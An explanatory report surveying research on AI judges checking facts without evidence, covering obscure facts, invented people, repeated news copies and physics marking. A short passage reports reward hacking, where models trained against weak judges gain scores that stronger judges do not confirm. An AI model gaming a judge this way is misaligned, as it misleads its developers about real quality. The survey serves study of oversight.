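# Which kinds of factual claims are hardest for AI judges to verify without evidence

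## What it means to judge a claim without evidence

An AI judge is a language model asked to decide whether a claim or an answer is correct. (A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text.) Sometimes the judge is also given a source document, a search tool or an answer key. Often it is given only the claim, so it must rely on what it learned in training and what it can work out. This is called closed-book judging, and its accuracy depends a good deal on the kind of claim.

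*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines the task strictly. The checker receives a single statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", and estimates the probability that it is true without consulting anything outside the model. This differs from checking whether a statement follows from a given passage, since the passage may itself be wrong. It also differs from asking a model how sure it is of its own answer, since the statement can come from anyone.

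### Where the judges work, and why they have no evidence

AI judges are most often used for grading. A developer who wants to know how often a new model answers correctly can have a judge mark thousands of answers for a small fraction of what human graders cost.

Judges also supply rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model's answers are scored, and training shifts the model towards answers that score higher. A program can score some mathematics and code, but for most other questions developers use an AI judge with a list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of the answer's real quality, the judge's biases, and noise. Training can therefore raise the score by raising the bias term alone. In medical and science tasks, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*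 (2026) found that training against weak judges gave large gains in score that a panel of three stronger judges did not confirm. So a judge that accepts some type of confident falsehood (a false claim stated with assurance, or backed by a plausible explanation) may train a model to produce more of it.

The public also asks AI assistants to check facts. Renault and colleagues, cited in *Fact-check?* (2026), counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 posts that called on Grok and found that people mostly wanted to obtain or verify information. Both assistants can search the web, so they are not strictly closed-book judges, but the numbers give an idea of the demand for quick verdicts.

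Judges are not always given evidence, partly because of cost. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) points out that answer keys are expensive at scale, that specialised questions need specialists, and that an AI agent answering open-ended questions in the real world will meet some for which nobody has prepared a key. The financial professionals who wrote test questions for *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) needed about an hour for each question and its answer. Existing keys can also be flawed. When Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 answers that GPT-4 had written as the key to a popular test, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

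Vazhentsev and colleagues put the delay from searching at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim, and a search that returns irrelevant pages can make the verdict worse. Sometimes the evidence exists but the judge isn't given it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, observe that standard judge templates have no place for the policy that the judged system was supposed to follow or the tools it called.

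### Four situations

"Without evidence" covers cases that have little in common. A judge facing a claim can be in one of four situations:

- The answer is in the text before it. The judge has to read and compare.
- The answer must be recalled. Somebody has written it down, and the judge either learned it in training or did not.
- The answer must be worked out. No stored sentence contains it, but a judge that knows the method and makes no slip can derive it.
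- Nobody can yet know the answer, because the event has not happened or the research has not settled the question.

Kumar and colleagues describe a case in which a judge needed the source text to catch an error. A user asked an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not allow it to determine the cost. A judge that saw only this careful-looking reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. On a larger collection of claims, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. (The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed items the judge flags and the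 share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5.) Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing source. The test's design partly guarantees this result, because its labels record whether a claim agrees with a particular document, and a judge cannot work out from general knowledge what that document contained. General knowledge is more useful for judging claims about the world at large.

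Badshah and colleagues distinguish two ways a judge can fail when it must rely on recall. It may never have learned the fact, which is likely for recent events, rare names and specialised fields. Or it may have learned the fact and still give a wrong verdict. A user can't tell from the verdict which of these happened, or whether the judge failed at all.

Working out an answer is a different skill from reading it in a text or recalling it. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found that a cheap judge did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra on verdicts it could read off the text, but much worse than GPT-6 Astra on verdicts it had to derive.

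Checking obscure facts about people, places and works depends on recall. These facts appear rarely in training text, so the judge may have little or nothing to recall. Checking a calculated physics answer means working it out, though the judge must also recall the right formula. News claims depend mostly on recall, sometimes with a bit of arithmetic when the claim depends on a statistic. Claims about events after the judge's training cutoff (the date its training data ends) are also a recall problem, but the judge has no memory of those events, even if they are widely known.

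Disputed science can fall into either of two situations. If the public is divided but researchers are not, the judge needs to recall what the research found. If the evidence itself is divided, part of the answer is still unknown, and a flat "true" or "false" would be a mistake. Predictions all fall into the last situation, where the best a judge can do is give a sensible probability or abstain, meaning refuse to give a verdict.

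None of the five kinds of claim starts out with its answer in the text the judge reads. A search tool or an answer key can add the answer to that text. Judging without either is closed-book judging.

### The 2023 finding

Researchers have documented this problem for about as long as they have used language models as judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice. It describes three ways to use a model as a judge: asking it to pick the better of two answers, asking it to score a single answer, or giving it a reference answer (an answer key) for comparison. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes that were not ties, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

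The results were worse for mathematics. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers from two weak models to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 trials. In 14 of the 20, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct. They had expected trouble on problems that GPT-4 could not solve, but were surprised that it also misgraded problems it could solve. In one, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One answer gave the total as $115 and the other as $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared that answer right. When asked the same question separately, without the two answers, it got the correct total of $280.

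Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before grading cut the failures from 14 to 6, but it still often copied the mistake from the answer it was grading. Having it solve the problem in a separate session and then showing it that solution as a reference cut the failures to 3.

This is history. Twenty trials is a tiny sample, GPT-4 is several generations old, and no leading model today would stumble over that sum. What lasted is the pair of explanations: a judge can fail because it can't find the answer, or because the answer under review pulls it off course. (Persuasive wording can add to that pull.)

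Krumdick and colleagues tested the first explanation. They had experts grade 1,200 answers to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning, and noted which questions each judge could itself answer correctly. They measured each judge's agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Grading single answers without a reference, GPT-4o scored 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. When it was given an expert's reference answer, its agreement on the questions it had got wrong rose to 0.81, so the low score came from the judge's lack of knowledge rather than from answers that were hard for anyone to grade. Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern. For Yi 1.5 34B, the gap between 0.23 and 0.18 is within the margin of error.

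All five judges are now old models, and the April 2026 revision of *No Free Labels* did not add newer ones. A stronger model can answer more questions, so it presumably misjudges fewer. But that is little evidence of how it behaves on the questions it still cannot answer, which are the ones people most want a judge for.

### Counting the errors

A judge that answers "true" or "false" can make two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that it calls true, and the false rejection rate is the share of true claims that it calls false. Papers often use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but the meanings of these terms vary between papers. Krumdick and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong answer that the judge passes, while Kumar and colleagues use it for a complaint about text that was fine.

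The two rates have to be read together, because a judge that calls every claim true has a false rejection rate of zero without checking anything. If only one claim in ten is false, that judge is also right 90% of the time. Real judges also seem to lean toward approval. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had twelve judges, several of them small, rate answers to 5,000 prompts without a reference, and the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), Chalamalasetti and Vajjala reported in 2026 that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

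Neither rate tells a user how far to trust an accepted claim, because that also depends on how many false claims came in. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and receives 1,000 claims of which 200 are false. It accepts 720 true claims and 60 false ones. Of the 780 it accepts, 60 are false, or 7.7%. Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 are false. The same judge accepts 450 true claims and 150 false ones, and 25% of what it accepts is false. With 800 false claims the figure is 57%. In general, if *p* is the share of incoming claims that are true, *a* the share of true claims the judge accepts and *f* its false acceptance rate, then

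share of accepted claims that are false = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *ap*).

The judge is no worse in the last case than in the first. The stream of claims is worse.

The same arithmetic distorts any survey that counts verdicts as facts. In the even split, the judge would accept 60% of the claims when only half are true. Someone who knew *a* and *f* could correct this by solving for *p*, because the share accepted equals *ap* + *f*(1 − *p*). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more careful version of this correction and notes that most existing systems either treat the judge's output as ground truth or adjust it with rules of thumb. Any such correction needs error rates that fit the claims being judged, so rates measured on easy geography claims would not correct a survey of claims about obscure novelists.

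Many judges also report their confidence, which can be assessed with two further measures. One is calibration, which is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated judge is correct on about 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting verdicts into bands of confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps. Good calibration is not enough by itself. If 80% of claims are true, a judge that answers "true, 80% sure" every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell true claims from false ones.

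ROC-AUC measures how well a judge distinguishes true claims from false ones. It is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect ordering. It is convenient because it doesn't depend on the share of false claims or on the threshold score for accepting a claim, but for the same reason it can somewhat overstate how well a judge works in practice. A judge that scores every false claim at 0.90 and every true one at 0.95 has a perfect ROC-AUC, yet it accepts every false claim if the threshold is 0.5. Some papers, including Li and colleagues', instead use ROC-AUC to measure how well a judge's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

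### Three literatures with three yardsticks

Evidence on closed-book judging comes from three bodies of research. Fact-checking research starts from claims people have made in public and scores a system against the verdicts of human checkers. There are often more than two possible verdicts: *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses supported, refuted, not enough information and conflicting evidence. AI-judge research mostly starts from answers written by models and measures agreement with human graders, who may be marking correctness or choosing the answer they prefer. Scalable oversight research studies how a weaker judge can supervise an AI system that knows or can do more than it does. Its experiments typically measure how much a procedure improves the judge's accuracy. Examples are debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides, and consultancy, in which one system argues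 for a single side that may be true or false. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves a related result: when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no statistical correction of its verdicts can cut the number of verified labels needed by more than half.

These scores don't belong in a single table, because the same number means different things in different tests. *Fact-check?* reports that on 188 posts rated by professional fact-checkers, Grok-3 agreed with a checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). Kumar and colleagues' judges also scored in the high fifties without a source, but on a measure where guessing scores 50, and the same judges reached nearly 80 with a source. The tests also differ in their mix of true and false claims and in the material the judge sees. A comparison between kinds of claim is reliable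 only when one experiment gives both kinds to the same judge under the same conditions.

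## Obscure facts about people, places and works

A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. Each passage in the training data shifts the model's parameters slightly, making its words a little more probable. The Eiffel Tower's location appears in thousands of passages, and their small shifts all push in the same direction. A minor footballer's birthplace may appear in only two or three, and the far larger amount of text about other footballers then changes the same parameters again.

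The model reliably learns which kinds of name go with which countries and which cities are common birthplaces. A false claim that names a likely city fits these patterns as well as the true claim does, or better if the real birthplace is unusual.

Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, measured the extreme case, where the trace is zero. They generated facts about 120 people who do not exist (birthplace, profession, language, instrument and sport), declared two thirds of them true and altered the rest. Then they measured how surprising a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, found each claim. For a claim whose ending has *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), surprise is

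*s* = −(1/*n*) Σ log P(token | everything before it),

so an ending that the model finds improbable has a high *s*. Subtracting the surprise of the ending that the model would itself have written leaves a gap, which is large when the model confidently expected something else. The gap was larger for a false claim about a well-known subject than for a true claim about an invented person 83% of the time. When both claims were about invented people, it was larger for the false one 49% of the time, which is guessing. Two models about twice the size did no better. Nothing could have, since no training text favours one birthplace over another for somebody who does not exist.

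The model's confidence in its own answer, computed without the claim, worked just as well (84%, compared with 83%). So this kind of score seems to measure mostly whether the subject is familiar, and only incidentally whether the claim is true.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on real but obscure facts, using about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer where the model had never produced it, and measured how often the model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one.

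One question used by Gekhman and colleagues asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B answered "BMW" with probability 0.76 and "Volvo" with probability 0.01. When asked to judge each proposed answer instead, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.98, so any threshold that accepted the right answer would also have accepted the wrong one. Yet a simple classifier that used the model's internal activations ranked both Volvo answers above every wrong one. The model had encoded the fact, but a stronger association kept it from showing in the output. Across the three models tested, such classifiers ranked answers better than any score taken from the model's output, by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. The researchers did not test larger models because doing so required too much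 computation.

### The test on nine datasets

Vazhentsev and colleagues ran the broadest test of judging such facts without evidence. It covered nine datasets, 18 methods and three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini). They added GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, for comparison.

Most of their evidence on obscurity comes from PopQA, a set of questions that records how many page views each subject's Wikipedia article gets. Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, an automatic check marked the answers, and a larger Llama model turned each question and answer into a plain statement. Removing vague statements left 5,494 claims. The false claims are therefore a small model's wrong guesses, which makes them plausible. Two examples from the prompt for the larger model illustrate this. One is that Kwak Hee-ju plays table tennis, when he was a footballer. The other is that the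 father of Sybilla of Normandy was Rollo of Normandy, which sounds right because the names match. Her father was Henry I of England, who was born more than a century after Rollo died.

The paper's precision figures suggest that about three quarters of the PopQA claims are false. Methods that did no better than guessing had a precision near 75%, and the precision of guessing equals the share of false claims. With that mix, a judge that accepted 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones would be wrong about half of the claims it accepted.

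Each judge saw ten worked examples and then had to write a sentence or two of explanation, followed by TRUE or FALSE. Averaged over the nine datasets, the ROC-AUC of these stated verdicts was 72.0% for the small models and 84.0% for GPT-4.1. Five Google search snippets per claim brought the small models up to 77.5%, so GPT-4.1 working from memory beat a small model with a search engine. The averages hide a very wide spread:

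| Claims (ROC-AUC of stated verdicts, %) | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 99.5 | 98.6 | 98 | 96 |
| Well-known companies | 92.3 | 89.5 | 88 | 88 |
| Encyclopedic facts, half of them altered (CounterFact) | 90.8 | 75.4 | 75 | 75 |
| Popular subjects, taken from long AI-written texts | 87.0 | 72.8 | 67 | 60 |
| Subjects of mixed popularity (PopQA) | 84.7 | 72.8 | 64 | 63 |
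| Subjects absent from Wikipedia, taken from long AI-written texts | 81.8 | 73.8 | 64 | 65 |
| Assorted statements by an early GPT-3 model | 80.3 | 74.3 | 72 | 72 |
| Real-world claims from fact-checkers (AVeriTeC) | 76.7 | 62.9 | 63 | 53 |
| Fact-checked claims in 25 languages (X-Fact) | 62.8 | 51.9 | 57 | 51 |

GPT-4.1's score falls from near perfect on cities to the low eighties on obscure subjects, and the small models fall from the high nineties to between 63 and 74. If the score behind each verdict is only TRUE or FALSE, ROC-AUC equals balanced accuracy, and GPT-4.1's false acceptance and false rejection rates on PopQA would average about 15%. Claims that human fact-checkers had selected were harder for GPT-4.1 than obscure facts, and multilingual claims were harder still, partly because the models declined to judge as many as 58% of the claims in some non-English sets.

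We cannot attribute the whole fall to obscurity, because the false claims differ too. A false city claim puts a city in the wrong country, whereas a false PopQA claim is one that a language model rated as likely. The closest to a like-for-like comparison is between two sets of claims from long AI-written texts, one on popular subjects and the other on subjects that Wikipedia does not cover. GPT-4.1 scores five points lower on the second set. The small models show no consistent drop: Llama gains a point, Ministral loses three and Phi-4-mini gains five. Perhaps even the "popular" subjects are obscure to models of that size, or perhaps the difference comes from the texts, which two different models wrote.

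Vazhentsev and colleagues also split the PopQA claims into five groups by page views. One way to check a claim that takes little compute is to measure the probability the model assigns to its text. This works better as subjects become more popular, and fails for subjects with fewer than 100 views. An obscure person's name probably makes a sentence so improbable that whether the claim is true makes little difference.

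Stated verdicts, by contrast, do best relative to the other methods on the rarest subjects, and their advantage shrinks as subjects become better known. Writing an explanation may help here because it lets the model use general knowledge. A judge that recalls only that Sybilla was a twelfth-century queen can still work out that Rollo lived far too early to be her father. The small models are still not good judges of rare subjects, but asking them for a verdict works better than measuring the probability they assign to the words.

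The best method on PopQA was again a classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Using Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 89.3%, well above the same model's stated verdicts and somewhat above GPT-4.1. That fits the Volvo case, but Vazhentsev and colleagues had trained the classifier on other PopQA claims. On the subjects absent from Wikipedia, where it had no such training, it did about as well as asking the model directly (73.5% against 73.8%). Either much of the hidden knowledge is hard to extract in general, or the classifier had learned something specific to PopQA.

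### Judging people who do not exist

ROC-AUC doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept false claims or reject true ones. Claims about invented people can again help show this, because the judge has no memory of them and must fall back on its default behaviour.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four judges 80 false and 80 true claims about invented people, like "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". "True" here means only that a claim matches the generated facts. The judges were Llama 3.2 3B, phi4 (14 billion parameters), Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with its smallest reasoning budget. When shown the claims without evidence, no judge accepted more than 1% of them.

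Some AI judges reject almost all false claims, but also almost all true claims that come without a source. In their earlier experiment, Metales and Grabenheinrich used phi4 and Llama 3.2 to screen claims that another model would then learn from, about 3,300 per judge. The two judges accepted 0.5% and 0% of the false claims about invented people, though a source contradicted some of these. They also accepted 0% of the true claims without a source. When a true claim did come with a source, phi4 accepted it 99% of the time and Llama 3.2 65% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly. Per run, it accepted about 2 of roughly 170 false claims and rejected about 198 of roughly 390 true ones, almost exactly those without a source. On unsourced claims, the judges did no better than a program that always answers "false".

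The picture changes once the judge sees a news report that repeats the claim. Strictly speaking this is no longer closed-book judging, but the reports in the experiment came from invented outlets and contained no independent evidence. The shares of false claims that each judge then accepted were:

| Judge | Claim alone | One report | Three identical copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
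|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | at most 1% | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | at most 1% | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | at most 1% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | at most 1% | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The judges accepted the true claims at nearly the same rates in every column. The reports made them more likely to label claims "true" but no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones. The two Gemini models, although they were stronger judges, were far more likely than the small models to accept a single report as true.

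Llama 3.2 accepted three copies of a report when they came from three outlets but never when they came from one, so it was responding to the variety of names. Attributing the reports to Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC did not raise acceptance for any judge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that the copies shared one source, it rejected every claim, including the true ones and those it would have accepted from a single unlabelled report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning sign, although the note implied only that the three reports should count as one.

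Letting the judges answer "Unsure" helped when a false claim came with one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "Unsure" for 89% of these claims and accepted 11%, while phi4 chose it for 68% and accepted 33%. The option didn't help when the claim appeared to be confirmed. Phi4 accepted 96% of false claims that came with three copies of a report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 100% of those that came with three differently worded reports.

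Memory gives a judge real protection against repeated false reports. When phi4 saw three copies of a report instead of none, its acceptance of false claims about facts it could be expected to know, such as an altered fact about a real person, rose from 7% to 24%. For invented people, acceptance rose from almost nothing to 90%. Copying is common outside the laboratory. Metales and colleagues found that at least 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles were near-copies of an article in another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. In a simulated news stream, showing the judge only one report from each group of copies cut the copied falsehoods it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, while reducing the truths it accepted by an average of at most 4.2 points. This method did not catch copies that an AI had reworded, which needed a different detector.

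### Gullible or dismissive

Invented people are an artificial test, and a judge might be less dismissive of real people with thin records. Some evidence on this comes from CREATE, a benchmark that asks models to find unusual chains of connection between two things, such as an actor and a film award. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to judge whether each link in a chain was true. To validate the judge's verdicts, one of the researchers checked 346 links by searching the web and found 274 true and 72 false.

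The judge caught 94% of the false links but also rejected 23% of the true ones. Because true links were far more common, only 52% of the links it rejected were false. When it accepted a link, it was right 98% of the time.

The two main sources of error were the judge's ignorance of obscure subjects and its misreading of what a link meant. When asked to assess a link between two musicians, Rick McPhail and Thees Uhlmann, the judge replied that there was no verifiable record of a musician called Rick McPhail, although he exists. In another case it denied that the computer scientist Edmund Clarke had ever worked at Harvard, on the grounds that he was a long-time professor at Carnegie Mellon, but Clarke had taught at Harvard first. In both cases the judge treated its own lack of knowledge as evidence that the claim was false, and said so confidently without having checked.

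This is a problem for the benchmark because a chain scores nothing if the judge rejects any of its links. With a 23% false rejection rate, a chain of three true links would survive only about 46% of the time (0.77³) if errors are independent. The judge is presumably most likely to wrongly reject the unusual connections that CREATE is supposed to reward. The errors seem to affect models fairly evenly, since Wadhwa and colleagues got the same ranking of six systems with two other judges. The newer GPT-5-mini had a lower balanced accuracy than gpt-oss-120b (0.82 against 0.86), and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini were below 0.70.

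When a bare claim concerns somebody unknown to the judge, the typical error is to reject a true claim. This is hard to reconcile with AI judges' general leaning towards approval unless the two errors have different causes. Most plausibly, a judge accepts a claim when something about it resembles support. An invented person provides nothing of that kind, but a partly familiar subject has known associations, such as B58 with BMW or Rollo with Normandy, that can make a false claim seem supported. The acceptance rates weakly support this explanation. In the experiment with copied reports, phi4 accepted 7% of the false claims about real subjects when given only the claim, and the two Gemini judges accepted 6% each. None of them accepted more than 1% of the false claims about invented people.

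If this is right, the most dangerous claims are about subjects obscure enough that the judge lacks the relevant fact but familiar enough that it fails to detect the gap, rather than about the most obscure subjects. Nobody has tested this directly. A test would need matched true and false claims at every level of subject popularity, and would have to report acceptance rates for each level as well as a ranking score.

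None of these experiments used a leading model of late 2026 as the closed-book judge. Such a model would surely recall more, since GPT-4.1 scored 12 to 22 points higher than the small models on PopQA and there is no reason to think the gains stopped there. But better recall mainly changes which facts count as obscure. It cannot help with invented people, where any improvement would have to come from the judge answering "unsure" more often.

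### Outside evidence runs out too

When a subject is obscure, letting an AI judge look up what it doesn't remember works less well than one might hope, because subjects that are rare in training text are often rare in other sources too.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, show how quickly the evidence thins out. They had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia from memory, starting with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles on the subjects linked from that one, and so on, to a total of about a million. For a sample of articles they extracted up to ten claims each and searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article could not influence what the search returned. GPT-4.1-nano then compared each claim with the evidence and marked it as supported, refuted or unverifiable. (This judge has its evidence in front of it. The closed-book part is the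 writing.)

| Distance from the first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 links | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 links | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

In a random sample of 1,000 articles, Wikipedia covered 56.7% of the subjects, but 30.5% of the claims about them could not be verified from it. For the subjects missing from Wikipedia, the researchers searched 133 selected websites. They found usable evidence on 72% of these subjects, but that evidence was not enough to verify 41.8% of the claims.

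A low share of refuted claims does not show whether a model is remembering or inventing details about obscure subjects, because refuting a claim takes a source that contradicts it, and hardly any source contradicts a made-up detail about a person nobody has written about. Saeed and Razniewski therefore give the model too much credit when they argue, from a refuted share that stays at 2% or below, that it does not assert more falsehoods as subjects get more obscure and that the evidence just does not cover what the model knows. Six links out, the true share of correct claims could be anywhere from 56% to 99%. In *LLMPEDIA*, a later paper presenting the project's website, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) more carefully describe the unverifiable claims as either long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, and say that the evidence does not settle which. They also warn that some of the encyclopedia's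 subjects may not exist.

Searches can support most of the claims in some articles. For the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and could not settle the other six, but the wider web search supported five of those six. However, a large academic conference is much better documented than most obscure subjects.

The same shortage limits what anyone can learn about closed-book judges. To score a judge, researchers need claims whose truth they can establish, so their test sets mostly leave out poorly documented subjects. PopQA can sort its subjects by Wikipedia page views only because they all have Wikipedia pages. Nobody knows how often a judge is wrong about subjects with too little documentation to test, such as village officials, minor session musicians and out-of-print novels.

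## Physics answers that have to be calculated

A stone dropped from 20 metres lands at 19.8 m/s, ignoring air resistance. The formula is *v* = √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and *h* is the height. Forgetting the 2 gives 14.0 m/s. A judge can't reject that answer by its units, since √(*gh*) also has units of speed, or by its rough size, since a stone dropped from 10 metres does land at 14.0 m/s.

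A judge has to calculate to tell whether a stone dropped from 20 metres lands at 14 m/s, ignoring air resistance. At that speed the stone has 98 joules of kinetic energy per kilogram, but the fall releases 196, so the answer leaves half the energy unaccounted for. A judge can work this out without having read about the stone, but it can't work out a minor footballer's birthplace. It may still miss the error if it replies without calculating or starts from the same wrong assumption as the answer.

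### The Durham study

The main evidence comes from *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026). The Durham University physicists had five leading models of late 2025 mark physics answers and compared the models' marks with those of human markers.

They used 1,151 short questions from British school exams and university textbooks, most worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and a majority vote of three human markers set the correct mark. They also used 771 questions from Durham's own exams, typically worth three to six marks. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered these, and the lecturers who set the questions marked the answers.

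The judges marked the school and textbook answers under three conditions:

- **Blind.** The judge saw the question, the answer and the number of marks available, and had to assess whether the science was correct. This is closed-book judging.
- **Correct solution.** The judge also saw the official solution, with instructions to compare the answer with it and to be strict.
- **False solution.** The instructions were the same, but the solution was wrong. A language model had altered it by, for example, doubling the main number, flipping a sign or introducing a factor of ten, while keeping its format.

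Durham does not release its exam solutions, so the judges marked the exam answers blind only.

Yeadon and colleagues measured the average gap between the judge's mark and the human mark, as a fraction of the marks available. If a judge gives one mark to an answer that humans gave two out of two, the gap is 0.5. On the school and textbook questions, individual human markers differed from the majority human mark by an average of 0.051. The "committee" in the table is the average of the five judges' marks.

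| Judge | School and textbook, blind | With correct solution | With false solution | University exams, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.226 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.202 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.250 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.226 |
| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 | 0.216 |

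These averages combine undeserved marks with wrongly withheld ones, but another of the study's figures helps to separate them. The humans gave full marks to 652 answers, on which the only possible error is to withhold marks. The committee's error on these was 0.079 blind and 0.084 with the correct solution. Given the overall averages, its error on the other 499 answers must have been about 0.19 blind and 0.08 with the solution. The correct solution therefore more than halved the error on faulty answers but did not reduce it on sound ones. Most of the blind error on faulty answers is presumably undeserved credit, since most of these questions carry only one or two marks.

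The committee's error on the exams, 0.216, is about one mark on a five-mark question. We can't tell how much of the increase comes from harder physics. Longer answers leave more room for disagreement about partial credit. Only one lecturer marked each exam question, so we don't know how often a second lecturer would have disagreed.

The judges were better at ranking answers than at marking them accurately. Yeadon and colleagues measured ranking with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when judge and humans rank the answers identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The committee's correlation was 0.70 on the exams. On the other questions it was 0.85 blind, 0.89 with the correct solution and 0.77 with the false one. Rank correlation can be high even when the marks are wrong, since the judges given the false solution withheld a large share of the marks that correct answers deserved.

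### Wrong answers that all five judges passed

In the blind condition, all five judges gave full marks to thirteen answers that the humans had given zero. All thirteen were answers to one-mark numerical questions. GPT-3.5's answers had sensible units and notation, but they typically contained a wrong power of ten, a missing unit conversion or a misapplied physical assumption. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the judges accepted plausible answers without checking the calculation.

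That is probably right for the missing conversions, but it doesn't fully explain the two examples they describe. One question asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool that is 28.0 by 8.5 metres and filled to a depth of 1.8 metres. GPT-3.5 answered 4,198,320 newtons, which is exactly the weight of the water (28.0 × 8.5 × 1.8 × 1,000 × 9.8). The textbook's answer is 28 million newtons, because the atmosphere also presses down on the water and adds about 24 million. A judge that checked GPT-3.5's answer by calculating the weight of the water would have confirmed it, because the arithmetic is correct.

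In the other example, a man eats 3,000 kilocalories and loses half of that energy by evaporating water, and the question asks how much water evaporates. Half is 6.28 million joules. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.26 million joules at boiling point but 2.42 million at skin temperature, so the answer is 2.78 kg with the first value and 2.59 kg with the second. The textbook's answer is 2.59 kg, and GPT-3.5's was 2.76 kg. GPT-3.5 seems to have used the value for boiling water, as a hurried judge would too.

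A judge can accept a wrong physics answer for at least two reasons. It may not have done the calculation, in which case more thinking should help, or it may share the answer's mistaken assumption, in which case more thinking may only make it more confident.

When the judges could see the official solution, the number of cases fell from thirteen to two. In one of those two, GPT-3.5's answer was about 5,882 newtons and the official answer was 5,760. All five judges either missed or accepted the 2% difference.

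On nine questions, all five blind judges made the opposite error, giving zero to an answer that the humans had given full marks. One question asks how much longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard American football field. The textbook gives 9.4 yards, and the judges rejected 9.361 yards, which is more precise. They also rejected reasonable rough estimates, such as the number of books that would fit in a library. Showing the judges the solution raised the number of these cases from nine to twelve. A solution gives the judge a number to compare answers with, but often doesn't include the range of acceptable answers.

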